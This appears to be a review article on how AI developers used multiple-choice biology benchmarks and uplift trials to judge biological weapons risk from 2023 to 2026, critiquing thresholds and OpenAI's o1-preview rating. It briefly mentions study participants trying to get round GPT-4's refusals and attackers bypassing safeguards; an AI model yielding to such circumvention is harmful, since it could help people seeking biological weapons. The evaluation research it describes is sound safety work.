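# Multiple-choice knowledge scores in AI developers' decisions about biological weapons risk, 2023 to 2026

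## What multiple-choice tests can and cannot show about biological weapons risk

The companies behind the best-known AI chatbots commonly test new models for dangerous abilities before release, including the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They cannot test this by letting a volunteer try to make one, so they rely on substitutes, the cheapest of which is a multiple-choice exam. The model answers hundreds of questions on hazardous biology or closely related laboratory work, and the developer counts the correct answers. The score then goes into the system card, a public report released with the model that describes its safety tests.

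OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all used multiple-choice scores to assess biological weapons risk between 2023 and 2026. The scores served first as evidence that a model was not dangerous, then as early warnings, and later as background information alongside written answers, expert judgment and trials with people.

For the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Questions with fixed answers and automatic marking made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Convenience explains much of this. A program can mark the answers, the same questions can be reused on next year's model or a competitor's, and the result is a single number that anyone can compare.

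### From a score to a release decision

A multiple-choice score affects a developer's decisions only through a safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called High capability for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is a person with basic scientific training but no specialist experience. The help has to go beyond what the novice could get from a search engine or a textbook, and the usual term for this extra help is uplift.

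A multiple-choice score measures only the model, so it takes a further argument to infer uplift, which concerns people working with the model. Much of the later dispute is about whether that argument holds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which sets out steps for testing whether a model enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The developer begins with public question sets, then compares the model with experts on questions about weapons development. In the most ambitious step, people carry out realistic but safe laboratory experiments, some with the model's help and some without. The reviewers object that no number at any step triggers a safeguard. This gap matters because a developer that hasn't fixed a number in advance can look at a score of 70% and decide afterwards whether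 it was high.

A developer can treat a test result as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability (rule-out evidence) or that it has one (rule-in evidence). It can also use the test as an early warning, by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level and testing any model that reaches it more closely. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would overturn their conclusion, and whether they wrote that down before testing.

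Many thresholds are based on a human baseline, the score of people, usually experts, on the same questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets its early-warning "yellow lines" this way. Its line for hazardous knowledge is a composite that includes an expert score of 60.5% on a public set of biology questions. Its line for fixing faulty laboratory procedures is an error rate of 41.3%, the average of the experts' error rates on two tests. Comparisons with experts are easy to understand, but they measure exam performance. The paper includes the caveat that real attackers face open-ended problems with no list of options to choose from.

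### What the tests ask

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, relies more on book knowledge than the other main tests. A typical biology question asks for a fact that a specialist in a sensitive field would know. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a public set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They argued that developers' own hazard tests were private and narrow, so outside researchers could not build on them. The team included researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new biotechnologies. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them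 on biology. Ho and Berg count 1,273 biology questions, presumably from a later version of the set.

A public test of how to make weapons would reveal some of the dangerous knowledge itself, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that precedes the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. While writing the test, they removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more hazardous questions. It is little evidence that the scores track a model's ability to help someone carry out more hazardous tasks.

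Li and colleagues also designed WMDP to measure unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, though people who cite its scores tend to leave this out. Their own unlearning method lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Ho and Berg find that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, and they suggest that the benchmark's use for unlearning may be a reason. Quiz questions can show whether knowledge has been removed from a model, but they can't show a developer whether a beginner could get through a month in the laboratory.

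LAB-Bench is closer to laboratory work. FutureHouse built it to find out whether AI systems could be useful assistants to biologists, not to assess weapons risk. The set holds about 2,400 multiple-choice questions, by the count in *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*. *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces a successor, lists their topics as finding information in the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, troubleshooting protocols (the written recipes for experiments) and various tasks in molecular biology. AI developers use parts of the set in their safety tests. Questions in one part, ProtocolQA, present a published protocol with an error added, describe the disappointing result and ask for the fix. OpenAI later rewrote ProtocolQA for free-text answers, as McCaslin and colleagues note. Another part, Cloning Scenarios, is about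 planning work with DNA.

Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the errors people really make, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a beginner whose experiment fails may well have had the correct protocol and made a mistake carrying it out. The first objection still holds, because an error planted in a text differs from a mistake in carrying out a protocol.

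BioLP-bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, covers similar ground in a different format. It tests whether a model can detect errors injected into laboratory protocols (*K-Bench*, 2026). According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers the safety tests of a coding model, the protocols span 11 laboratory techniques, and the model has to find the mistake that would make the experiment fail while ignoring changes that make no difference. The model answers in its own words and another model grades the answer, so BioLP-bench is an open-ended test, although it is often listed with multiple-choice ones. For example, the protocol threshold of 41.3% averages expert error rates on BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA.

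The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is SecureBio's attempt to ask about problems that practising virologists run into. According to Ho and Berg, its questions often combine text and images, frequently depend on tacit knowledge, and are meant to have answers that a search would not find. Tacit knowledge is what practitioners know but rarely write down. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai says that a question generally gives the model a virology laboratory scenario with the necessary information and asks it to identify which factors matter. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties.

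That figure does not apply to every SecureBio test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, reports results on 350 SecureBio virology questions with an average human score of 40%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, describes VCT as an updated version of that evaluation and puts expert accuracy on it at 22%. An expert baseline is specific to the questions, marking method and group of experts used to produce it. Applying the 22% to the older set, or the 40% to the newer one, would make the comparison with the model badly wrong.

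OpenAI also has its own multiple-choice test, usually called the tacit knowledge test, which it made with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions span all five stages in OpenAI's account of how someone creates a biological threat, and they concentrate on places where tacit knowledge would be the bottleneck. OpenAI wants them to be obscure enough that a person would have to track down the people who wrote the relevant papers, or know people in the field, to answer one. OpenAI keeps the questions private, so outside readers cannot judge whether they are that obscure. It does provide two human baselines, 80% and 63%. A model that scores 70% is above one and below the other, so the choice of baseline can determine what the result appears to mean.

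### Marking and guessing

The same percentage can represent very different performance on different tests. A model that picked letters at random would score about 25% on WMDP. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score of 25.0% on BioLP-bench, the highest of the four models it compares. BioLP-bench requires a model to find the fatal mistake in a lab protocol and state it in free text, which a model could rarely do by guessing.

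A single-select question has exactly one right option, so a blind guess among five options succeeds 20% of the time. In a multiple-response question, one or more options may be right, and the model must select every right option and no others. Five options allow 31 possible answers (2⁵ combinations, minus the empty set), so a blind guess succeeds about 3.2% of the time. A guesser who knew that exactly two of the five options were right would still have to choose among ten pairs.

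VCT uses the multiple-response format, as Wallace and colleagues note, and one misjudged option makes the whole answer wrong. The virologists' average of 22.1% therefore does not mean that they know only a fifth of their specialty. Suppose, for illustration, that every question has five options and that an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. That expert would get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74^5), which is close to the virologists' average.

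Guessing inflates WMDP scores. If a person either knows the answer or guesses at random among the four options, a score of 60.5%, the expert baseline that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses, corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers. This calculation is crude, because real experts have hunches and can rule out implausible options. It still shows why a score of 60% on one test can't be read as nearly three times as good as a score of 22% on another.

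### Why a fail says more than a pass

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Ho and Berg similarly consider poor results on biological benchmarks in general reassuring and good results highly ambiguous.

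A simple calculation with invented numbers shows where this lopsidedness comes from. In a group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, so the prior probability of danger (the probability before anyone sees a test result) is 10%. All 1,000 take an easy exam. The dangerous models pass 95% of the time, because a model that can guide someone to a weapon will nearly always know the basics. The harmless models pass 60% of the time, because a model can know a lot of biology and still be no use to an attacker.

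Of the 635 models that pass, 95 are dangerous, so if all we know about a model is that it passed, the probability that it is dangerous is about 15%. Of the 365 that fail, 5 are dangerous, or about 1.4%. The probability before the test was 10%, so failing cuts it to about a seventh, while passing raises it by half and still leaves the model unlikely to be dangerous.

If the harmless models improve until 95% of them pass as well, the passes are 95 dangerous and 855 harmless models, and the fails are 5 dangerous and 45 harmless. Exactly 10% of the models in each group are dangerous, the same share as before the exam, so the result no longer helps identify the dangerous ones. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them or informs a decision. Real tests have moved quickly towards saturation, as Justen documents in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology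 benchmarks*.

A developer that wants rule-in evidence, meaning evidence that a model is dangerous, needs an exam that harmless models rarely pass. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of 100 dangerous models pass and only 2% of 900 harmless ones do. Then 50 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones pass, so 74% of the models that pass are dangerous. But failing becomes weaker evidence that a model is harmless, because half of the dangerous models also fail.

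| Invented exam | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 1.4% | 15% |
| Saturated | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Hard | 50% | 2% | 5.4% | 74% |

Nobody can say for certain which row a real test belongs in, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous on which to measure pass rates. People have to judge from the content of the questions. On that basis, Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it is very difficult and tests practical knowledge of virology. They think that a model outscoring experts on VCT lends some credibility to the idea of uplift for amateurs, though they remain sceptical about inferring uplift from any test of this kind. However, VCT is so difficult that specialists average only 22.1%,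 and a model could fail it and still be a good tutor for a beginner, who may need much simpler help than the questions require.

Some sceptics hold that the main obstacles to making a weapon are physical skill, which people learn at the bench and cannot get from text, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Multiple-choice questions measure neither. Ho and Berg answer that expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that much tacit knowledge is not physical, so a model that does well on questions about tacit knowledge should make sceptics slightly more concerned. That seems fair, but how much more concerned depends on how many harmless models would do just as well. If the sceptics are right, a model could answer every question correctly without bringing a novice any closer to a weapon, and the 60% in the invented example is far too low.

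Passing several exams is not much stronger evidence of danger than passing one. If a model passed two easy exams and the results were independent, the probability of danger in the example would rise from 10% to about 22%. But the results are not independent, because good scores on WMDP and ProtocolQA both depend on knowledge from the same textbooks and journals, so the second pass adds less than the first. A pass is weaker evidence still when the test is public, because the model may have been trained on the questions and answers, which would raise its score without making it more useful to an attacker. Private question sets such as OpenAI's give some protection against this, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

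McCaslin and colleagues warn that a low score can result from a lack of ability, from testers who did not get the best out of the model, or from safeguards that suppressed its answers. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, since attackers may find better ways to prompt a model or get round its refusals. In their unlearning work, Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was still present after their method had lowered the scores. They trained a simple classifier to recover the answers from the model's internal states, and it did only slightly better than chance. A system card that gives only a percentage, without explaining how the testers got it, does not show whether a low score reflects a lack of ability.

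An exam can serve as an early warning even if a pass is only weak evidence of danger, because a false alarm leads only to further testing. In the invented example, a developer could use the easy exam as a filter, sending the 635 models that pass to experts and laboratory trials and setting aside the other 365, 5 of which are dangerous. Whether missing 5 is acceptable depends on how bad the worst case is, and a potential pandemic is very bad. The filter also becomes less useful as more models pass. Once 950 of the 1,000 do, the developer has to run the expensive tests on nearly all of them.

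## 2023 to August 2024: the first safety frameworks and the first scores

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published no score for the model on hazardous biology. The system card, printed with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), relies on expert judgment. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in biological risk, to probe the model for dangerous behaviour. Those who worked on weapons put questions they had chosen to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and compared how long the research took. The research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was that GPT-4 could gather public but hard-to-find information for people without scientific training. The experts also found that many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that could set an attacker back.

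The comparison with search engines was a rough measurement of uplift, made before the frameworks existed. But OpenAI did not report how many questions there were, how many concerned biology (the exercise also covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons) or how much time GPT-4 saved on average. Without these details, nobody could repeat the exercise on the next model and compare the results.

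OpenAI did have biology scores for GPT-4, but it presented them in the report as evidence of general ability and did not mention them in its discussion of weapons. GPT-4 scored 87 out of 150 on a semifinal paper of the USA Biology Olympiad, a competition for school students, which put it in the top 1% of people who took the exam. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 43, around the 32nd percentile. The automated safety tests in the system card measured how readily GPT-4 produced content such as hate speech or advice on self-harm, not how much it knew.

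### Thresholds without tests

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It defines a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, and each level requires stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", whether by spreading capabilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. The increase was relative to what people could already do with resources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

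This wording contains no test or score. It also doesn't specify how skilled the person receiving the help would be, although Anthropic expected the risk to rise first from non-state attackers and chose biological weapons as its first area of work. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. For this, Anthropic set a threshold of passing at least 50% of a list of tasks, where a pass meant succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It could set that threshold because it had already drafted example tasks. For biology it had only a plan, in which experts would first work out which attacks were plausible, then which capabilities would make them more likely, and then what to measure. It warned that people disagreed about each step.

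In its policy, Anthropic mentions multiple-choice questions only as an example of a first screen. It might give a model a simple multiple-choice test for certain risks and run a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well. That is a sensible use of an easy test, but Anthropic doesn't specify what score counts as doing well, so it is left to decide for itself when the thorough evaluation is needed.

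The policy also has a safety margin, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one, and it promised to test after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level at one test would therefore have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, less than the sixfold increase needed to reach the dangerous level. But applying this margin to a biology exam requires knowing what a model with one-sixth of the dangerous amount would score. Nobody knew that in 2023, because nobody had identified a dangerous model to use as a reference.

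If a model triggered a clear warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If it then decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Developers need some way to discard bad tests, but this provision also allows Anthropic to replace a threshold after a model has crossed it. Outsiders would have to judge from the published reasons whether the test was bad or just inconvenient for Anthropic.

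OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and set out four levels of risk. It used a single scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk level remaining after safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with a model.

| Level in December 2023 | What the model provides | What OpenAI could do if this level remained after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
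| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Release the model |
| Medium | Meaningfully improved help that makes existing experts better able to create a known threat | Release the model |
| High | The ability for an expert to develop a novel threat, or meaningfully improved help that lets anyone with basic training create a threat | Develop the model further without releasing it |
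| Critical | The ability for an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, help that lets anyone create a known threat, or automation of the whole technical process | Neither release it nor develop it further |

OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate course in biology. The first version of High therefore covered two different dangers, since it included both specialists who get a new weapon and beginners who get an existing one. OpenAI was willing to release a model rated Medium because the experts it would help already had most of the necessary knowledge and had reputations to lose.

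OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and, like Anthropic, left tests out of the biological definitions. It did include a sample scorecard with placeholders for the results. In this sample, the evidence for a Low rating on biology consists entirely of comparisons between people. Professionals with doctorates and undergraduates write instructions using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT, and those with GPT do as well as those without it. The sample for cybersecurity includes multiple-choice questions on which the model scores well below people. So OpenAI had considered using an exam as evidence to rule out a risk, but its first template for biological risk did not include one.

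### The early-warning study

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind the next month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students with GPT-4 had the ordinary version, and some spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals.

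Each participant wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each of OpenAI's five stages. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also worked on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, designed the tasks around different biological agents so that nobody would learn every step of making any one weapon. Participants had five hours, and the median expert and the median student each finished in a little over three.

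A specialist with a doctorate in virology graded the answers without knowing whether GPT-4 had helped, a second expert confirmed the grades, and a model checked them again. The graders scored answers out of ten for accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. On accuracy, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how hard the participants found it.

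GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that part of this increase could be due to the long answers language models tend to write. GPT-4 did not save the participants time or make the tasks feel easier, and marks for innovation were low in every group.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a correction for having made many comparisons, which raised the standard of evidence for each one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. A reader could take the data as a null result or a modest positive one, depending on which comparison they considered the main one.

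With only 25 people in each arm, the study was also too small to rule out an effect that might matter. By a standard approximation, a single comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is already fairly large. If the correction covered five measures on five tasks for both groups, or 50 comparisons, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. If marks on a task had a standard deviation of two points, GPT-4 would have had to add about 2.2 points out of ten for the study to be likely to detect the effect. OpenAI itself noted that conventional statistics guard mainly against false alarms, but that a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm when testing for dangerous capabilities.

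The researchers also tried to assess whether the improvement mattered in practice by counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which they treated as a mark of increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not significant. In principle, only a 10 meant that someone had completed the task, but very few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks, so a stricter cut-off would have left very few people to compare.

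OpenAI said it did not know what score would be dangerous. It wrote that nobody had yet established how much extra access to information would meaningfully increase risk, and that the answer would probably change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain. A study with more statistical power would have measured GPT-4's effect more precisely, but it would not have shown whether a gain of 0.88 points was tolerable. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, which suggested that laboratory access and expertise were the more likely obstacles.

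One reason OpenAI used people was that a person can rephrase a question, notice a mistake and ask a follow-up, and so may get more out of a model than a fixed set of questions does. This gives reason to be wary of replacing the trial with a multiple-choice exam. An exam is still tempting because it avoids the trial's burdens and risks. OpenAI had to pay participants, run background checks, build secure software and supervise the experts in person with their phones confiscated. Each repetition would also teach another group of people more about biological threats.

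### What GPT-4o's 69% added

In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results on questions that experts had written to be hard to answer by searching the web. The best models did about as well as biology doctoral students who could spend an hour on each question and look up anything. The institute also found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Even if later progress had been much slower, models would soon have reached a threshold based on expert knowledge.

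These results are compatible with the small improvements in OpenAI's study. A model can match a doctoral student's knowledge and still add little to the work of an expert who has the internet and several hours to use it. The institute saw a need to move on to uplift trials and tests of longer scientific planning.

In August 2024, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* that GPT-4o scored 69% on the tacit knowledge test. OpenAI rated the model's biological risk Low. The card's biology page explains the rating in one sentence, saying that the model did not advance the ability to create biological threats enough to meet the threshold for Medium.

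The 69% is a "consensus@10" score, which normally means that the model answers each question ten times and its most common answer counts. If a model picks the right option 60% of the time on a question, a vote of ten raises its chance of getting it right to at least 73%, counting a tie as half. Voting can also lower the score, because it makes mistakes more consistent on questions where the model tends to pick the same wrong option. The method is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the 69% isn't directly comparable with a score from single attempts.

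OpenAI gave the score without a human baseline or a threshold. It also did not say how many questions the test had, or whether it tested the public version of the model or the research version that answered dangerous questions directly. If OpenAI used the same questions for the later *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, GPT-4o's score falls between the expert baselines of 80% and 63% reported there, but readers in August 2024 did not have those baselines.

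The missing threshold is more awkward because of how OpenAI defined Medium. In December 2023 it had listed tacit knowledge as an example of the help that would move a model from Low to Medium, so a score of 69% on tacit knowledge questions seems, if anything, to be evidence for Medium. However, Medium requires help that improves what experts can do, and experts may already know the answers the model got right. The questions may also cover too little of what an attacker would need. These are good reasons to treat the score as weak evidence of danger, but they don't make it evidence of safety.

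The Low rating more likely rested on a second trial with people, which comes first in the biology section of the card. The tacit knowledge score comes later, in a short paragraph about additional automated tests. In the trial, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or the research version of GPT-4o. The questions again covered all five stages, and OpenAI presented the pass rates in a chart without discussing them in the text. This trial at least addressed the framework's question of whether people do better with the model than with existing resources.

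Outsiders therefore cannot identify any effect of the 69% score on the rating. The score could have informed the decision only if a different result, such as 85%, would have led OpenAI to rate the model differently or test it further. The card does not specify such a result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviewed the results and recommended the rating, may have had one in mind, or may have compared the score with those of earlier models. But if OpenAI does not publish a threshold, outsiders cannot check whether it has changed.

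OpenAI was more explicit about persuasion, another risk in the same card, and had registered its thresholds before testing. Articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than material written by people, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. That was enough to move GPT-4o's text marginally into Medium, and since the overall rating followed the highest category, the whole model was rated Medium. One can dispute whether three comparisons out of twelve should count for so much, but the test was able to change the model's rating.

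### The argument for harder tests

By August 2024 some people who wanted dangerous-capability tests to be taken seriously were arguing that the tests had to be much harder, because sceptics could discount every high score. If a model does very well in a biology olympiad, a sceptic can reply that the facts are on the internet. If it then matches doctoral students on questions that a search can't answer, the sceptic can reply that knowing facts is different from getting an experiment to work in a particular laboratory.

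FutureHouse's questions about faulty protocols partly addressed that reply. Models still did much worse on them than researchers with doctorates, although the researchers could use tools and the models could not. Even if a model did well on these questions, a beginner might not know what to ask it, or might lack the practical skill to follow its advice.

Each objection is reasonable, but together they allow a developer to release its model whatever the result, because it can treat a failing score as a sign that the model is probably safe and a passing score as a sign that the test was too easy. Proponents of this argument worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards. If the models were dangerous by then, nobody would have a test ready that could show it.

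They proposed starting from a result that would convince a sceptic and working backwards to a test. The ideal would be a randomised trial in which people without expertise try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, each with perhaps three months, $50,000 and a simple but secure laboratory. Half would have an AI system to guide them, and the other half only the internet. Cost or ethics might rule out the full trial, but a developer could design the closest practical substitute and agree in advance which results would require action.

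The best part of this proposal is agreeing in advance, which does not require a laboratory. OpenAI could have attached a threshold to the tacit knowledge test with almost no effort. After a laboratory trial, people would still have to argue over whether a 5% success rate was frightening enough or whether it had to be 50%. If both groups did well, the trial would show that biological weapons were alarmingly accessible but give little reason to put safeguards on the model.

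There is also a case for using several tests at different levels of danger instead of a single very demanding test. Many people have worked in a laboratory for a few months, and someone with that experience could teach a beginner the basic techniques. A trial limited to complete beginners might miss the danger of a model that was no use to them but very useful to someone who had dropped out of a biology degree.

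A small laboratory trial could also miss a dangerous model. Suppose that 50 people with no expertise try to make a virus with the model's help and 50 try without it, and that three succeed, all of them with the model. If the model made no difference, all three successes would still fall in that group about 12% of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

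## September 2024 to April 2025: OpenAI's case that o1-preview was not High risk, and the tests that followed

On 12 September 2024, about a month after its card for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) published a system card for o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI raised its rating for biological risk from Low to Medium because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It did not rate them High, reasoning that creating such a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace", so non-experts would still be unable to do it.

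A great deal depended on that sentence, because OpenAI's framework did not allow it to release a model while the risk remained High.

OpenAI had decent evidence that o1-preview was useful to experts. It asked 44 biology experts to make 5,575 comparisons between answers to long questions about biological threats. Each comparison set an answer from one of several models against one from a human expert who could use the internet, drawn from the three highest-scoring answers in OpenAI's GPT-4o tests. A research version of o1-preview, without the safety training that teaches a model to refuse, won 72% of its comparisons on accuracy, while GPT-4o won 51.5%. The research version also won 74% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. That second result is some evidence against OpenAI's case that the model was not High risk, because beginners need instructions that are easier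 to follow. But the experts judged the procedures without anyone trying to carry them out.

The evidence about laboratory skills was much thinner. OpenAI was developing a laboratory study with the Bioscience Division of Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the models before the study was finished. In the meantime it used ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as early indicators of success at laboratory tasks, along with its own tacit knowledge test. All three were multiple-choice. OpenAI also tested whether the models could do a laboratory assistant's computer work, such as ordering DNA, and the models mostly failed. Failing at that work does not show that a model would be bad at coaching a person through laboratory tasks. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in a trial that included novices, but it described no such trial for o1-preview.

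OpenAI's sentence also sets a higher bar than its framework does. Under the framework, a model is High risk if it gives meaningfully improved help that lets someone with basic training create a threat. A model that can't replace laboratory skills could still meet that definition by making such a person much more likely to succeed.

### Righetti's two questions

Luca Righetti, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and wrote in a personal capacity, examined OpenAI's evidence in October 2024 in a post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. He asked two questions of each test. Is it clearly easier than helping a novice, and does the model clearly fail it? OpenAI needed a yes to both. If a test is harder than helping a novice, a model can fail it and still be a useful helper. If the test is easier but the model passes, the result can't rule anything out. (Righetti's employer had funded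 the FutureHouse benchmark that supplied two of the three tests.)

| Test | o1-preview, research version | o1-preview, near-final release version | Experts | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Clearly failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 74.5% | 73.1% (final version 81%) | About 79% | Probably | No |
| Tacit knowledge test | 69.1% | 66.7% | Not reported | Hard to tell | Hard to tell |
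| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 36.4% | 60% | No | Well behind experts |

Righetti attributed the first column of scores to a near-final version of o1-preview. In OpenAI's charts, those scores belong to the research version, and the near-final release version scored one to three points lower. The correction does not affect his argument.

His critique is strongest on ProtocolQA. A model that couldn't pick out the mistake in a common protocol from a list of options would probably be a poor guide for a beginner, but o1-preview did well. The final version scored 81%, about two questions out of 108 better than the 79% that FutureHouse reported for experts, who could search the web. OpenAI did not mention the expert score in its card.

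The comparison slightly favors the model because OpenAI counted o1-preview's most common answer over 32 attempts, whereas the experts presumably answered each question once. However, the experts could search the web, and it is unclear whether o1-preview could. Neither difference justifies the claim that the model failed, since even the lowest of its three scores, 73.1%, is only about six points below the experts' score.

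The tacit knowledge test was harder to judge, because OpenAI kept the questions private and gave no human score. Righetti pointed out that 69% might already be expert level, since difficult exams often contain bad questions. Only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had uncontroversially correct answers. Only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, were free of errors. An average can also obscure differences between topics. A model that scored 90% on questions about one pathogen and 40% on questions about another could average around 66% and still be very useful to someone interested in the first pathogen.

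OpenAI wrote that o1-preview's research version and o1-mini outperformed GPT-4o on this test by a "non-trivial" amount. In the chart, GPT-4o and the near-final release versions of o1-preview and o1-mini all scored 66.7%, and the research versions scored two to three points higher. A month earlier, GPT-4o's own card had reported a score of 69%, using a vote of ten attempts. OpenAI's rating rose from Low to Medium while the score on this test hardly moved, so this test can't have been what persuaded OpenAI that the new models were more dangerous.

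Cloning Scenarios produced the only clear gap between o1-preview and the experts. Its questions require predicting the result of a series of steps that cut, copy and join pieces of DNA. OpenAI used 33 of them, so o1-preview's score of 39.4% corresponds to 13 correct answers. If we treat those 33 as a sample from a larger pool of similar questions, a standard 95% interval runs from about 25% to 56%, which narrowly excludes both the 20% expected from guessing and the experts' 60%.

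Answering the Cloning Scenarios questions is probably harder than helping a novice. According to FutureHouse, experts need specialist software to solve them and typically spend 10 to 60 minutes on each. Some biological threats require no cloning, and others may require simpler cloning than the questions do. So a model that fails the test could still explain to a beginner why an experiment had gone wrong.

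Righetti also suspected that o1-preview's 39.4% was too low, because the model had to answer in one go, without the experts' software. In a pilot study published a month after OpenAI's card, the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models tools that included DNA software, and saw no clear effect on the cloning questions. But a person working with a model may do better than the model alone. As Righetti read the results for GPT-4o, novices answered 20 to 30% of long biology questions correctly with the internet alone and 50 to 70% with GPT-4o. In the o1-preview card, GPT-4o on its own scored close to zero on similar questions. If those numbers are comparable, testing a model by itself can badly understate what a beginner could do with it, though Righetti cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between.

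He wrote that he couldn't tell from these tests whether o1-preview was High risk, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. He also gave OpenAI credit for publishing enough for an outsider to check, which other developers had mostly not done.

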